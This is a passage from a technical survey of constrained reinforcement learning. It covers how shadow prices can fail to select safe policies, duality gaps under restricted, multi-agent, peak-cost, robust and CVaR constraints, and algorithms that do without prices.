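| λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 | Anything | 0 to 1/2 |

In each of the first four rows, the agent breaks at least one requirement. In the second, it spends half its time in regions 1 and 2 combined, but the requirements add up to two thirds. In the fifth row, the agent can meet both requirements, for example by choosing region 1 or 2 at random and staying there, but it then gets no reward. The optimal policies include a correct one only when both prices are 1.

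At those prices the dual value is 1/3, the same as the constrained optimum, so the problem passes the value and attainment tests. But the agent receives the same reward everywhere, so every policy is optimal at those prices, and finding the right one is as hard as solving the original problem. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues don't consider the example contrived. They expect such ties to be widespread, because constrained problems often need randomised policies, while priced problems can always be solved by a deterministic one.

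### A small error in the price

In practice, designers estimate prices, and a price that is slightly wrong removes the tie in favour of a wrong policy. In the one-step example:

| Price λ | Optimal action | Expected cost | Expected reward | Upper bound d(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.99 | risky | 1 | 10 | 5.807 |
| 6 | either, or any mixture | 0 to 1 | 4 to 10 | 5.8 |
| 6.01 | safe | 0 | 4 | 5.803 |

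An error of less than 0.2 per cent in the price moves the expected cost to more than three times the budget or to zero. The upper bound barely changes, so a designer who watches only the bound would not notice. An error in the reward has the same effect. At a price of 6, an agent that overestimates the reward of the risky action by 0.01 always takes that action.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) describes this instability for problems with several rewards combined using fixed weights. Almost every choice of weights leads to a deterministic policy. A randomised policy is optimal only if the vector of weights is exactly perpendicular to a face of the trade-off surface, and a tiny error in the weights moves the optimum to a corner.

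Their running example has two states, two actions and two rewards. Both states are equally likely at the next step, whatever the agent does, and the discount factor is 0.5. To restate it as a CMDP, keep the first reward and let the cost be the amount by which the total second reward falls short of its maximum, 8.5. For runs that start in the first state, the priced optimum changes only twice as the price rises:

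| Price | Total reward | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| Between 1 and 5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Above 5 | 4 | 0 |

With a budget of 3.5, the best policy is equivalent to choosing each of the first two policies in the table with probability 1/2, and it earns a reward of 9.5. It is optimal only at a price of 1, where both of those policies are also optimal, so tuning the price more finely cannot make it the only optimal choice.

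### When a price does select a solution

A shadow price passes the selection test if every priced optimum meets every budget and uses up each budget that has a positive price. This can happen in several ways.

A correct price selects the safe policy in the simplest case, when the priced problem has a single optimum. By the containment result, that policy must be the constrained optimum, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out. In a finite CMDP, a single optimum must also be deterministic, so this case cannot arise when the constrained problem needs a randomised policy.

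Several priced optima are harmless if they all have the right cost. With one constraint and a positive price, this happens when the line of slope λ touches the curve of best reward against budget only at b. In a finite CMDP the curve is made of straight segments, so b must lie at a corner and λ must be strictly between the slopes on either side. In the example from Lu and colleagues, a budget of 0.5 is at a corner, and any price strictly between 1 and 5 selects the right policy. The curve has only finitely many corners, so a budget that comes from a regulation or a safety target will rarely fall on one.

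The lowest achievable budget is an exception because it is always at the left end of the curve. If the budget in the one-step example is 0, every price above 6 selects only the safe action. In a finite problem, a complete ban can therefore be easier to enforce with a price than a limit that allows some risk, provided the price is comfortably above the minimum.

With infinitely many actions, the curve can bend everywhere. In the square-root example, choosing x brings a reward of √x and a cost of x. If the budget is 0.25, a price of 1 selects x = 0.25 alone, and a price 10 per cent too high lowers the cost only to about 0.21. Ramirez and colleagues state that in convex problems with the right multipliers, the constrained optimum is the only priced optimum if the objective is strictly convex (strictly concave when maximising). Reward in a CMDP is linear in the occupancy measure, so the ordinary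 objective is never strictly concave in that measure. Some remedies for ties add a curved term to the reward.

Finally, the constraint may not bind, because the agent could earn the unconstrained maximum reward within the budget. The price is then 0, but it passes the selection test only if every reward-maximising policy stays within the budget. If the risky and safe actions both had a reward of 10, a price of 0 would be correct, but the agent could still take the risky action every time. Any positive price would lead it to the safe action without losing reward.

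### Can one reward express a constrained goal?

These ties are central to a dispute about the reward hypothesis. The hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits it with organising much of the field's research but argues that it holds only under implicit conditions. Goals with constraints are a natural place to look for cases where the hypothesis fails.

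Several results suggest that a single reward is enough. By the zero-gap theorem, the priced problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one at the correct price. Lu and colleagues prove that the set of reward totals achievable by stationary randomised policies is convex, contradicting a belief held for more than a decade. Every Pareto-optimal policy (one that no other policy can beat on one reward without doing worse on another) therefore maximises some fixed weighted sum of the rewards. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove a stronger result for runs of fixed length. When randomised policies are allowed, the Pareto-optimal policies are exactly those that are optimal for some choice of strictly positive weights, so pricing reproduces the entire trade-off curve.

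Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that constraints can specify tasks that no weighted sum of rewards can. Szepesvári writes that the reward hypothesis "appears to be limiting" for problems with constraints. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, apply the argument to living things. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping risk within a survival budget. The animal's optimal policy may have to be random, but every single-reward objective has a deterministic optimal policy, so no single reward represents the goal.

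This argument applies to every reward, including ones that are not weighted sums of the original reward and cost. In the one-step example, a probability of 0.3 is optimal only if the reward gives both actions the same value, and then every other probability is optimal too.

The two sides prove compatible results because they use different tests for whether a reward expresses a goal:

| Test | One-step example at a price of 6 |
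|---|---|
| The priced problem gives the right value | Passes: both values are 5.8 |
| The constrained optimum is among the priced optima | Passes: a probability of 0.3 is optimal |
| Every priced optimum solves the constrained problem | Fails: always taking the risky action is also optimal |
| The reward ranks all policies as the goal does | Fails: all policies tie |

The positive results concern the first two tests, and the negative results concern the last two. Qiu and colleagues make a similar distinction between coverage (whether the weights can reach every good policy) and controllability (whether a choice of weights determines which one the agent gets). In their example, two actions have reward pairs (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). With equal weights, every mixture of the two actions scores 0.5, so the weights cover every mixture but don't determine which one the agent gets.

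Passing the second test alone means little, because even a reward of zero for every action passes it. That reward makes every policy optimal, including the constrained optimum, but expresses no goal. The correct prices in the monitoring problem produce a reward of this kind, although they also give the right value once we account for the budgets.

The ranking test comes from Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, and prove that a reward can reproduce those preferences exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Constrained goals can violate two of these. Suppose the designer prefers any policy within the budget to any policy that exceeds it, and otherwise prefers more reward. In the one-step example:

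- *Independence* says that mixing two options with the same third option should not reverse a preference between them. The designer prefers always safe to always risky, which breaks the budget. Now mix each with the safe action, giving the original option a weight of 0.2. The first mixture is still always safe and earns 4. The second takes the risky action with probability 0.2, stays within the budget and earns 5.2, so the preference reverses.
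- *Continuity* says that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B. Let A take the risky action with probability 0.3, B always play safe and C always take the risk. Adding any amount of C to A exceeds the budget, which makes the mixture worse than B. With none of C, it is better than B. No mixture is equally good.

Independence fails because the budget limits an average, so whether a risky run is acceptable depends on how many other runs are safe. This could be taken as evidence that the reward hypothesis is too narrow or that such preferences are irrational. Bowling and colleagues aimed to specify when the hypothesis holds, not to affirm or refute it. Hamidi and Deacon accept the resulting theorem but argue that biological drives often don't meet its conditions, because variables such as body temperature have lethal limits.

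Ranking policies correctly is a stricter test than selecting the right one. In the example from Lu and colleagues, a price of 3 selects the right policy for a budget of 0.5. But it gives a value of 4.8 to a policy with reward 6.6 and cost 0.6, and a value of 4 to a policy with reward 4 and no cost, so a policy that exceeds the budget ranks above one that respects it. This does not matter if training finds an exact optimum, but it does if training stops at a slightly worse policy.

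A designer could avoid the need for random policies by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the state. In the one-step example, the designer could then give a reward of 1 for the risky action when the number is below 0.3 and for the safe action otherwise, which makes the right policy the only optimal one. But the designer must already know the right policy to write this reward. Bowling and colleagues similarly object that defining goals through behaviour leaves the agent little to work out.

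Even where a suitable reward exists, it may be hard to find. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested fixed weights on a navigation task with up to three behavioural constraints, trying seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. A smaller proportion of policies succeeded as constraints were added, and with three constraints, none of the 343 combinations produced a policy that performed well and met the requirements. Failure on a coarse grid does not prove that no weights work, and imperfect training may explain some of the failures. Still, if the only useful weights lie on the boundaries between deterministic policies, a grid search is likely to miss them.

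## Restrictions on policies that open a duality gap

An ordinary CMDP has no duality gap because the agent may use any policy, including policies that act at random or use memory. Designers often allow fewer policies. They may require an agent to always do the same thing in the same situation, because random actions are hard to defend in a safety-critical system. They may also run several agents that randomize independently. Paternain and colleagues' zero-gap theorem doesn't cover these cases, and the gap can be positive.

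Under the conditions below, the dual value is the highest reward that a lottery over the allowed policies can achieve within the budget. The duality gap is therefore the reward the designer gives up by forbidding such lotteries.

### The lottery principle

The principle requires finitely many constraints, bounded rewards and an allowed policy that satisfies Slater's condition. The reward and cost of a lottery must also be the probability-weighted averages of the rewards and costs of its policies. This is true of expected totals but not of tail or variance measures.

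Let L(b) be the highest expected reward of any lottery over allowed policies, provided the lottery's expected cost is at most b. P(b) is now the highest expected reward of a single allowed policy under the same cost limit.

1. At a fixed price, the priced value of a lottery is a weighted average of the priced values of its policies, so it cannot exceed the best of them. Allowing lotteries therefore leaves the bound d(λ) unchanged at every price, and the dual value D stays the same too.
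2. A lottery between two lotteries is itself a lottery, so the curve L is concave. By the same argument as in the 2019 proof, the problem with lotteries has no gap, so D = L(b).
3. The gap in the original problem is D − P(b), which equals L(b) − P(b).

If the designer forbids random choices in the one-step example with a budget of 0.3, the agent must always play safe, and P(b) falls to 4. The dual value is still 5.8, so the gap is 1.8. The agent could earn 5.8 if it were allowed to choose "always risky" with probability 0.3.

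With one constraint, an optimal lottery needs at most two policies, and with m constraints it needs at most m + 1. A designer who has trained two neural networks, one slightly over the constraint's limit and one slightly under, can therefore get the benefit of a lottery by choosing one at random at the start of each run.

The principle can fail without Slater's condition. In the earlier example, where action n has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1/n, any lottery that meets a budget of 0 has a reward of 0, but the dual value is 1. If only finitely many policies are allowed, linear programming duality makes Slater's condition unnecessary.

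A single agent with memory can run the lottery itself by drawing at the first step and remembering the result. One agent can therefore have a positive gap only if a rule prevents it from drawing or remembering. In the multichain example, that rule was the restriction to stationary policies, which fell short by 0.5.

### Deterministic policies

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy is optimal at any fixed price, so banning randomness leaves the dual value unchanged. The gap is the difference in reward between the best randomised policy and the best deterministic one. In Rawat's engine-replacement problem, it is 4.6727 − 3.4545, or about 1.22. The ban also makes the problem harder to solve. Linear programming finds the best randomised policy efficiently, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is efficient in every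 case.

The gap disappears if the state itself is random enough. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) assume that the problem is non-atomic, meaning that no single state has positive probability, either at the start of a run or after any transition. Deterministic policies can then achieve every combination of reward and cost that randomised policies can. The set of these combinations is convex, so the gap is zero under Slater's condition.

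Suppose the agent in the one-step example first observes a number x, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and takes the risky action whenever x is below 0.3. This policy is deterministic, but it has the same cost (0.3) and reward (5.8) as the best random policy.

The agent can do better if the reward depends on x. Suppose the reward for the risky action is 8 + 4x, which still averages 10. The best policy takes the risky action only when x is above 0.7, and it earns 6.22. A price of 6.8 leads to this policy, because 8 + 4x − 6.8 exceeds the safe reward of 4 when x is above 0.7. The only tie is at x = 0.7, which has probability zero, so the price passes the selection test in addition to the other two.

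When the reward does not depend on x, the correct price is 6, and every policy is still optimal at that price. A non-atomic state therefore closes the duality gap but does not guarantee that optimizing with a price will produce the right policy.

Rozada and colleagues regard their condition as mild because physical systems are usually subject to continuous noise. A linear system with Gaussian noise satisfies it if the starting state is also random. A robot that always starts in the same position violates it, because its first action has nothing random to depend on. A deterministic policy that imitates a randomized one may also have to switch sharply between neighbouring states, and a smooth neural network can only approximate those switches.

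### Teams that randomise independently

Two robots can lift a crate only if both try at the same time. Lifting it earns a reward of 1. The cost is 1 if one or both robots try. They act once, and the expected cost must not exceed 0.5.

If the robots randomise independently, each should try with probability 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. They then lift the crate 8.6 per cent of the time. One robot tries alone 41.4 per cent of the time, which uses up budget for no reward. With a shared coin, both could try on heads and neither on tails.

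| What the robots may do | Best reward within the budget |
|---|---|
| No random choices | 0 |
| Independent random choices | 0.086 |
| One shared random draw | 0.5 |

At a shadow price of λ, a joint attempt is worth 1 − λ, a lone attempt −λ and no attempt 0. The dual function is therefore max(1 − λ, 0) + 0.5λ, and its minimum is 0.5, at λ = 1. This equals the reward the robots get with a shared draw, so the duality gap is 0.414 when they randomise independently.

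*On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) proves that when all agents observe the same state, the gap is positive exactly when no optimal joint policy lets them randomise independently. Once the price is fixed, the team has an unconstrained problem, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. Independent agents can follow that policy because it needs no coordinated random draws. The dual value therefore equals the value of the best joint policy. The paper's two-agent example has a gap of 3/4.

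They also describe the difficulty in terms of occupancy measures. Requiring the agents to choose actions independently adds a quadratic equation for each state and joint action, and the solutions do not form a convex set. No known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time, although efficient algorithms exist for constrained problems with one agent and unconstrained problems with many.

The crate problem shows that a theorem in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) cannot hold as stated. The theorem says that the gap is zero for teams whose members have different private information and no common source of randomness. The crate problem meets its assumptions, since it has finitely many actions, bounded rewards and costs, and a policy that satisfies the constraint with slack, but its gap is positive.

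The proof goes wrong when it applies a minimax theorem to agents that each privately draw a plan for the whole run. The minimax theorem requires the set of joint distributions these draws can produce to be convex. An equal mixture of "both robots try" and "neither robot tries" is not in that set, because private draws would sometimes leave one robot trying alone. Averaging each robot's probabilities separately makes the set convex, but the reward is then no longer linear along the average. The proof works if the agents share a single draw, so its conclusion is correct for that larger set of joint policies.

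The longer paper, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023), repeats the theorem and introduces a fictitious coordinator that uses the team's common information to give each agent a rule for acting on its private information. The paper does not let the coordinator choose these rules at random, so that the coordinated system matches a team of independent agents. If the coordinator could randomise and every agent knew the outcome, the team would have a shared source of randomness.

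In practice, a shared lottery may require very little communication, because the agents can agree on a random number before the run and use it to choose a joint plan. If they all observe a non-atomic state, they may not need the random number. Rozada and colleagues show that deterministic joint policies are then as good as any joint policy. Independent agents can follow these deterministic policies, so their gap is also zero.

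### Limits on the peak cost of a run

A designer may care more about the highest cost at any single step of a run than about the total cost. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues show with a small example that a limit on the expected peak cost can produce a duality gap. At each step, an agent can stop, which gives a reward of 4 and no cost and ends the run, or continue, which gives a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expected peak cost must not exceed 0.4.

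They consider stationary policies, which stop with the same probability p at every step. Such a policy earns

R(p) = (8 − 4p)/(0.1 + 0.9p).

The peak is 0.5 if the agent continues at the first step and 0 if it stops, so the expected peak is (1 − p)/2. The budget requires p to be at least 0.2. Reward falls as p rises, so the constrained optimum is R(0.2) = 7.2/0.28 = 25.71.

In the priced problem, R(p) − λ(1 − p)/2 is a convex function of p, so its maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1. Hence

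d(λ) = max(80 − 0.1λ, 4 + 0.4λ).

The two lines cross at a price of 152, where the dual value is 64.8 and the gap is 39.09. The printed proof gives the price as −152 because the constraint term has the wrong sign, but the size of the dual value is right.

Applying the lottery principle gives a policy that earns the missing reward. At the start of the run, the agent chooses "always continue" with probability 0.8 and "always stop" with probability 0.2. Its expected reward is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 4 = 64.8, and its expected peak is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

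| Policy | Expected reward | Expected peak | Runs with a peak of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Always continue | 80 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Stop with probability 0.2 at each step | 25.71 | 0.4 | 80% |
| Lottery: 0.8 always continue, 0.2 always stop | 64.8 | 0.4 | 80% |
| Stop with probability 0.0244 at each step | 64.8 | 0.488 | 97.6% |

Once the agent has continued, the peak of that run is 0.5 whatever happens next, so stopping later gives up reward without reducing the peak. A stationary policy must still stop with the same probability at every step, because the state is always the same. Adding the highest cost so far to the state would solve the problem, because the agent could then randomise at the first step and, if it continued, always continue after that.

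The stationary policy in the last row of the table shows why the usual proof of a zero gap fails. It has the same occupancy measure as the lottery, and so the same reward, but a higher expected peak. The peak depends on how costs are grouped into runs, which an occupancy measure does not record.

The lottery does not help if every run must stay at or below 0.4, because 80 per cent of its runs reach 0.5. The same share of runs reaches 0.5 under the constrained optimum with p = 0.2, so a limit on the expected peak gives individual runs little protection. Under the stricter rule, the agent must always stop, and it earns 4. A lottery cannot do better, because every policy in it would have to obey the rule.

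A price can enforce the stricter rule if it applies to the amount by which the peak exceeds 0.4. Continuing produces an excess of 0.1 and raises the reward by at most 76, so any price above 760 makes stopping the best choice.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate the peak with a recursion that takes the larger of the current cost and the expected later peak. This gives the correct expected peak in their example, but it can be too low in other problems. Suppose a cost of 0.1 is followed by a final cost of either 0 or 0.15, with equal probability. Without discounting, the recursion returns 0.1, because the average final cost is only 0.075. The true expected peak is 0.125, the average of 0.1 and 0.15.

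### Planning for the worst-case model

A robust CMDP allows for uncertainty about how the environment behaves. The designer specifies a set of possible transition models and judges each policy by its lowest reward and highest cost over that set. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* gives a two-state example with a positive duality gap. We can describe the example as a computer that needs maintenance.

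The reward is 1 in each step that the computer runs and 0 in each step of maintenance. Maintenance lasts one step, after which the computer runs again. While running, it can request maintenance for the next step, and the request succeeds with an unknown probability between m and M. The expected discounted number of maintenance steps must be at least ρ for every probability in this range. In CMDP terms, each step outside maintenance has a cost of 1, and the budget is 1/(1 − γ) − ρ.

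Suppose that the computer requests maintenance with probability q in each running step. Maintenance displaces rewarded work, so the worst model for reward has the highest success probability, M. The worst model for the constraint has the lowest, m. The guaranteed reward and the guaranteed amount of maintenance are

reward = 1/[(1 − γ)(1 + γqM)] and maintenance = γqm/[(1 − γ)(1 + γqm)].

If m and M were equal, the two quantities would always add up to 1/(1 − γ). Reward would then fall linearly as maintenance rose, and there would be no gap. With an uncertain model, the best guaranteed reward is a convex function of the required maintenance, so a straight line between its endpoints lies above it. Solving the constrained and dual problems and subtracting gives

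gap = (M/m)ρ × [ 1/(1 + (M/m − 1)(1 − γ)ρ) − (1 + γm)/(1 + γM) ],

for any ρ that the computer can guarantee.

The numbers printed in the paper are a discount factor of 0.5, success probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75, and ρ = 1. No policy can meet this requirement, because even a computer that always requests maintenance can guarantee only 2/9. The stated gap of 21/22 is therefore invalid, but the formula gives a positive gap for a feasible requirement. With ρ = 1/9:

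- The constrained optimum has q = 8/17 and a guaranteed reward of 1.7.
- The dual value is 19/11, or about 1.727, at a price of 27/11 per unit of maintenance.
- The gap is 3/110, or about 0.027.

The gap closes if a lottery assigns half of the runs to a policy that never requests maintenance and the other half to one that always requests it. The first policy guarantees a reward of 2 and no maintenance, and the second guarantees a reward of 16/11 and maintenance of 2/9. The average reward is 19/11, which equals the dual value, and the average maintenance is 1/9, which exactly meets the requirement.

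When the model is uncertain, what a lottery over policies guarantees can depend on whether the model is chosen before or after the policy is drawn. The principle averages each policy's worst case, as if an opponent chose the model after seeing the drawn policy. If the opponent must choose before the draw, the lottery guarantees at least as much reward and at most as much cost, because the same model may not be the worst for every policy. The order makes no difference in the computer example, because the model has no effect on a computer that never requests maintenance.

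In *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) build an algorithm for robust constrained problems that relies on a zero duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* points out that their proof uses a different policy space, obtained through a randomisation trick. A zero gap over policies that include a lottery is compatible with a positive gap over ordinary stationary policies.

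A problem can still be hard to solve after its duality gap is closed. Zhang and colleagues provide an efficient method for one class of uncertainty, but they find that a popular family of iterative methods, which works for robust problems and for constrained problems, cannot tractably solve problems that are both robust and constrained.

### Algorithms without prices

When there is a gap, one can search directly for the best allowed policy, without using prices. This avoids the errors that a gap can cause in a price-based method, but it does not recover the reward that the lottery would earn. In the peak-cost example, the best stationary policy within the budget earns 25.71, compared with 64.8 for the lottery.

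Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), introduced with the original version of the computer example, evaluates the current policy under the worst-case models. If the policy breaks a constraint by more than a small tolerance, RRPO changes it to reduce that violation. If the policy meets the constraints and its reward is close to or above the current target, RRPO records the policy and makes its reward the new target. If only the reward falls short, RRPO changes the policy to increase it.

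After T rounds, the shortfall in reward and the permitted violation are each of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the largest difference between the transition probabilities of any two possible models. Further training does not remove the c term, which the first version of the proof omitted by mistake. In the computer example c is 0.5, so the guarantee may be weak there. A method by Kitamura and colleagues avoids the c term, but the number of rounds it needs grows as 1/ε⁴ for an accuracy of ε, compared with 1/ε² for RRPO.

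The experiments compared RRPO with CRPO, an older price-free algorithm that ignores model uncertainty. On a grid with a short risky path and a long safe one, CRPO learned the short path and RRPO the long one. When a car had to climb a hill without going too fast, both algorithms reached the goal under normal gravity, but RRPO incurred far less constraint cost when gravity was stronger. These comparisons mainly show the benefit of planning for uncertainty. A test on a simulated running robot with an energy limit is more informative about prices, because it compared RRPO with a price-based method that was also robust. RRPO earned more reward within the limit.

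For robust limits on peak cost, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues combine the reward and the constraint in a different way. They express reward as a loss between 0 and 1 per step and minimise

max{ total loss/β, peak − budget },

using the worst-case model for each term. When the policy is far over budget, the second term is larger and the algorithm reduces the peak. Otherwise it reduces the loss. They prove that the resulting policy earns at least as much as the constrained optimum and exceeds the budget by at most 1/[(1 − γ)β].

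Their example shows that this guarantee allows a policy to exceed the budget. If the loss in each step is the amount by which the reward falls short of 8, divided by 8, and β is 100, the minimum is at a stopping probability of 0.1, where both terms equal 0.05. The policy earns 40, well above the constrained optimum of 25.71, because its expected peak is 0.45 instead of 0.4. This overrun of 0.05 is within the guaranteed limit of 0.1. A designer who needs the original budget to hold must therefore tighten it in advance or choose a larger β.

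The method was trained in simulation with random changes in gravity. On a pole-balancing task, its peak cost was zero when the changes were larger than in training, while a price-based method broke the limit. On the running robot, it stayed below the limit under changed gravity and earned the most reward of the methods compared. One price-based method in that test limited total cost rather than peak cost, so it solved a different problem. Another, from *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, did limit peak cost but was trained without the changes in gravity, so its lower reward may reflect that training rather than its use of a price. The paper reporting these tests leaves a convergence proof for its training algorithm to future work.

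For teams, Chen and colleagues propose an algorithm without shadow prices in which each agent updates its own policy. The team checks the safety constraints in random order and tries to satisfy the first one it finds violated by more than a tolerance. If it finds none, it improves the reward. The remaining error depends on how much the benefit of a joint action differs from the sum of the benefits of each agent's part. In the crate problem this difference is large, because the agents benefit only if they lift together.

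They also reanalysed the usual price-based algorithm and found that its bound on constraint violations includes a term equal to twice the duality gap. Kahe and Kebriaei (2024), in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, accept such a gap and solve the dual problem because it is easier to distribute among agents. They have each agent keep its own estimate of the prices and prove that these estimates converge to a common value.

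Neither the price-based nor the price-free algorithm is always better for teams. In Chen and colleagues' example with a gap of 3/4, every policy that the price-based algorithm generates breaks a constraint, even if it solves each priced problem exactly. The price-free algorithm approaches the best independent policy, in which each agent takes one of its actions with probability 1/4. With a suitable starting point and a step size of 0.001, it is within 0.014 of those probabilities after about 51,000 updates. In a second example, the price-based algorithm finds the optimum in one round, but the price-free algorithm never meets the constraint if the two agents' initial probabilities of choosing the first action add up to 1. Its updates preserve that sum, and no policy with that sum meets the constraint.

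## Safety measures that are not averages over runs

The lottery principle assumes that the cost of a lottery is the weighted average of the costs of its policies. Limits on rare but serious outcomes often break this assumption. A designer may care about the worst 10 per cent of runs, how much the cost varies between runs, or the chance that a run includes an accident. Whether a price can enforce such a limit depends on how the lottery's measure compares with the average of its policies' measures.

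### What a lottery does to each measure

Suppose an agent acts once, choosing between a risky action with reward 1 and cost 1 and a safe action with reward 0 and cost 0. A lottery selects the policy "always risky" with probability 0.05 and the policy "always safe" otherwise.

| Measure of the cost | Always safe | Always risky | Weighted average | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
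| Probability of a cost above 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Variance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 90% quantile | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |

Conditional value at risk is the mean cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 10%. The 90% quantile, also called value at risk, is the lowest cost that at least 90% of runs do not exceed.

A probability is the mean of a variable that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so it averages exactly. The lottery principle therefore applies to limits on the probability of an accident.

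A lottery's variance and conditional value at risk are never below the weighted average and can be far above it. In the table, risky runs are 5 per cent of all runs but half of the worst 10 per cent. Variance is a poor safety measure on its own because an agent that always takes the risky action has a variance of zero.

The lottery's quantile can be below or above the average. At a probability of 0.05 it is below, but at a probability of 0.5 it is 1, above the average of 0.5.

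### A gap that lotteries cannot close

Now suppose the mean cost of the worst 10 per cent of runs must be at most 0.5. If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, this mean is 10p until p reaches 0.1, and 1 after that. The limit therefore allows p to be at most 0.05, which is the constrained optimum.

In the priced problem, the agent maximises p − λ × min(10p, 1). This is a convex function of p, so its maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1. Hence

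d(λ) = max(0, 1 − λ) + 0.5λ,

which has its minimum of 0.5 at a price of 1. The gap is 0.45, although the agent may randomise as it likes. The dual value is what the agent would earn if half of its runs were risky and the measure averaged to 0.5, but the true conditional value at risk of that lottery is 1.

Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis (2022), in *Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming*, give a similar example for any worst share α and budget β between 0 and 1. The optimum is αβ and the dual value is β, so the gap is (1 − α)β. The gap vanishes as α approaches 1, where conditional value at risk becomes the ordinary mean. The agent in their example observes continuous random numbers before it acts, so its state is non-atomic. A non-atomic state closed the gap for deterministic policies under an expected-cost limit, but it does not close this one.

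### Fixing the threshold

The gap closes if the designer rewrites the constraint. Let Z be the total cost of a run and α the worst share. Conditional value at risk has the formula

CVaR(Z) = min over t of [ t + E[max(Z − t, 0)]/α ].

Raising the threshold t by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by the same amount times Pr(Z > t)/α. The two effects balance where a share α of runs costs more than t, so the best threshold is a quantile of the cost. As *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023) points out, the designer does not know this quantile before planning. The repair therefore includes a search:

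1. The limit CVaR(Z) ≤ b holds exactly when some threshold t satisfies t + E[max(Z − t, 0)]/α ≤ b.
2. For a fixed t, this is the same as E[max(Z − t, 0)] ≤ α(b − t), which limits an ordinary expected cost. The agent pays this cost at the end of the run, and its size depends on Z, so the state must record the cost accumulated so far.
3. Each threshold now gives a standard CMDP, with no duality gap under the usual conditions. The constrained optimum is the highest of their optimal values. If costs are never negative, only thresholds between 0 and b need checking.

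In the example, a threshold t between 0 and 0.5 limits p to at most 0.1(0.5 − t)/(1 − t). This limit is 0.05 at t = 0, about 0.033 at t = 0.25 and 0 at t = 0.5, so the best threshold is 0. At that threshold, the constraint is that the expected cost is at most 0.05. Its dual function is max(0, 1 − λ) + 0.05λ, which has a minimum of 0.05 at a price of λ = 1, so there is no gap.

The original dual problem sets the price first and then evaluates each policy at its own best threshold, which is 1 for "always risky" and 0 for "always safe", so it averages two values that no single threshold produces together. The repair is to set the threshold before the price. The same method works for variance, which is the minimum over t of E[(Z − t)²].

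A quantile limit needs no search. Suppose the 90% quantile of the cost may be at most 0.5, so p may be at most 0.1. Pricing the quantile gives a dual value of 0.55, while the optimum is 0.1. This limit is equivalent to requiring that the cost exceed 0.5 with probability at most 0.1, and pricing that probability gives a dual value of exactly 0.1. Both versions allow the same policies, so whether there is a gap can depend on how the designer writes the constraint.

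If the quantile is the objective instead, a search is needed. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) minimises the probability of missing a reward target, raises the target to the quantile that the new policy achieves, and repeats.

### What the repair costs

Recording the accumulated cost in the state multiplies the number of states, so a grid with 2,500 positions and 225 cost levels has 562,500 states. If runs have a fixed length and the cost is not discounted, the state can instead record the threshold minus the cost so far. One solution at a given price then covers every threshold, as with a tracked budget, although the best price still differs between thresholds.

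Learning is also harder because the penalty arrives only at the end of the run. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that the usual formulation can have degenerate solutions. They redesign it so that the agent receives a reward at every step and repeated updates converge, and they bound the error from discretizing the cost variable.

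*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) gives an early method that adds the running cost to the state and solves the priced problem with that state. When conditional value at risk is the objective and there is no separate constraint, the agent does not need to randomise. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) explains that, for a fixed threshold, the expected shortfall is linear in the action probabilities, so working backwards from the last step finds an optimal deterministic policy.

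Another approach tracks a risk level that changes during the run, instead of the accumulated cost. This approach is less reliable. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) shows that the value this approach computes for a policy can differ from the policy's true conditional value at risk.

### Averaging before measuring risk

Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis also prove that the gap is zero if the designer averages over part of the randomness before applying the risk measure. Suppose the agent makes many risky-or-safe choices each day, and the limit applies to the 10 per cent of days with the highest expected cost. If the agent takes the risky action with probability 0.5 every day, the expected cost is 0.5 on all days, including the worst. The agent earns 0.5 per choice, which equals the dual value.

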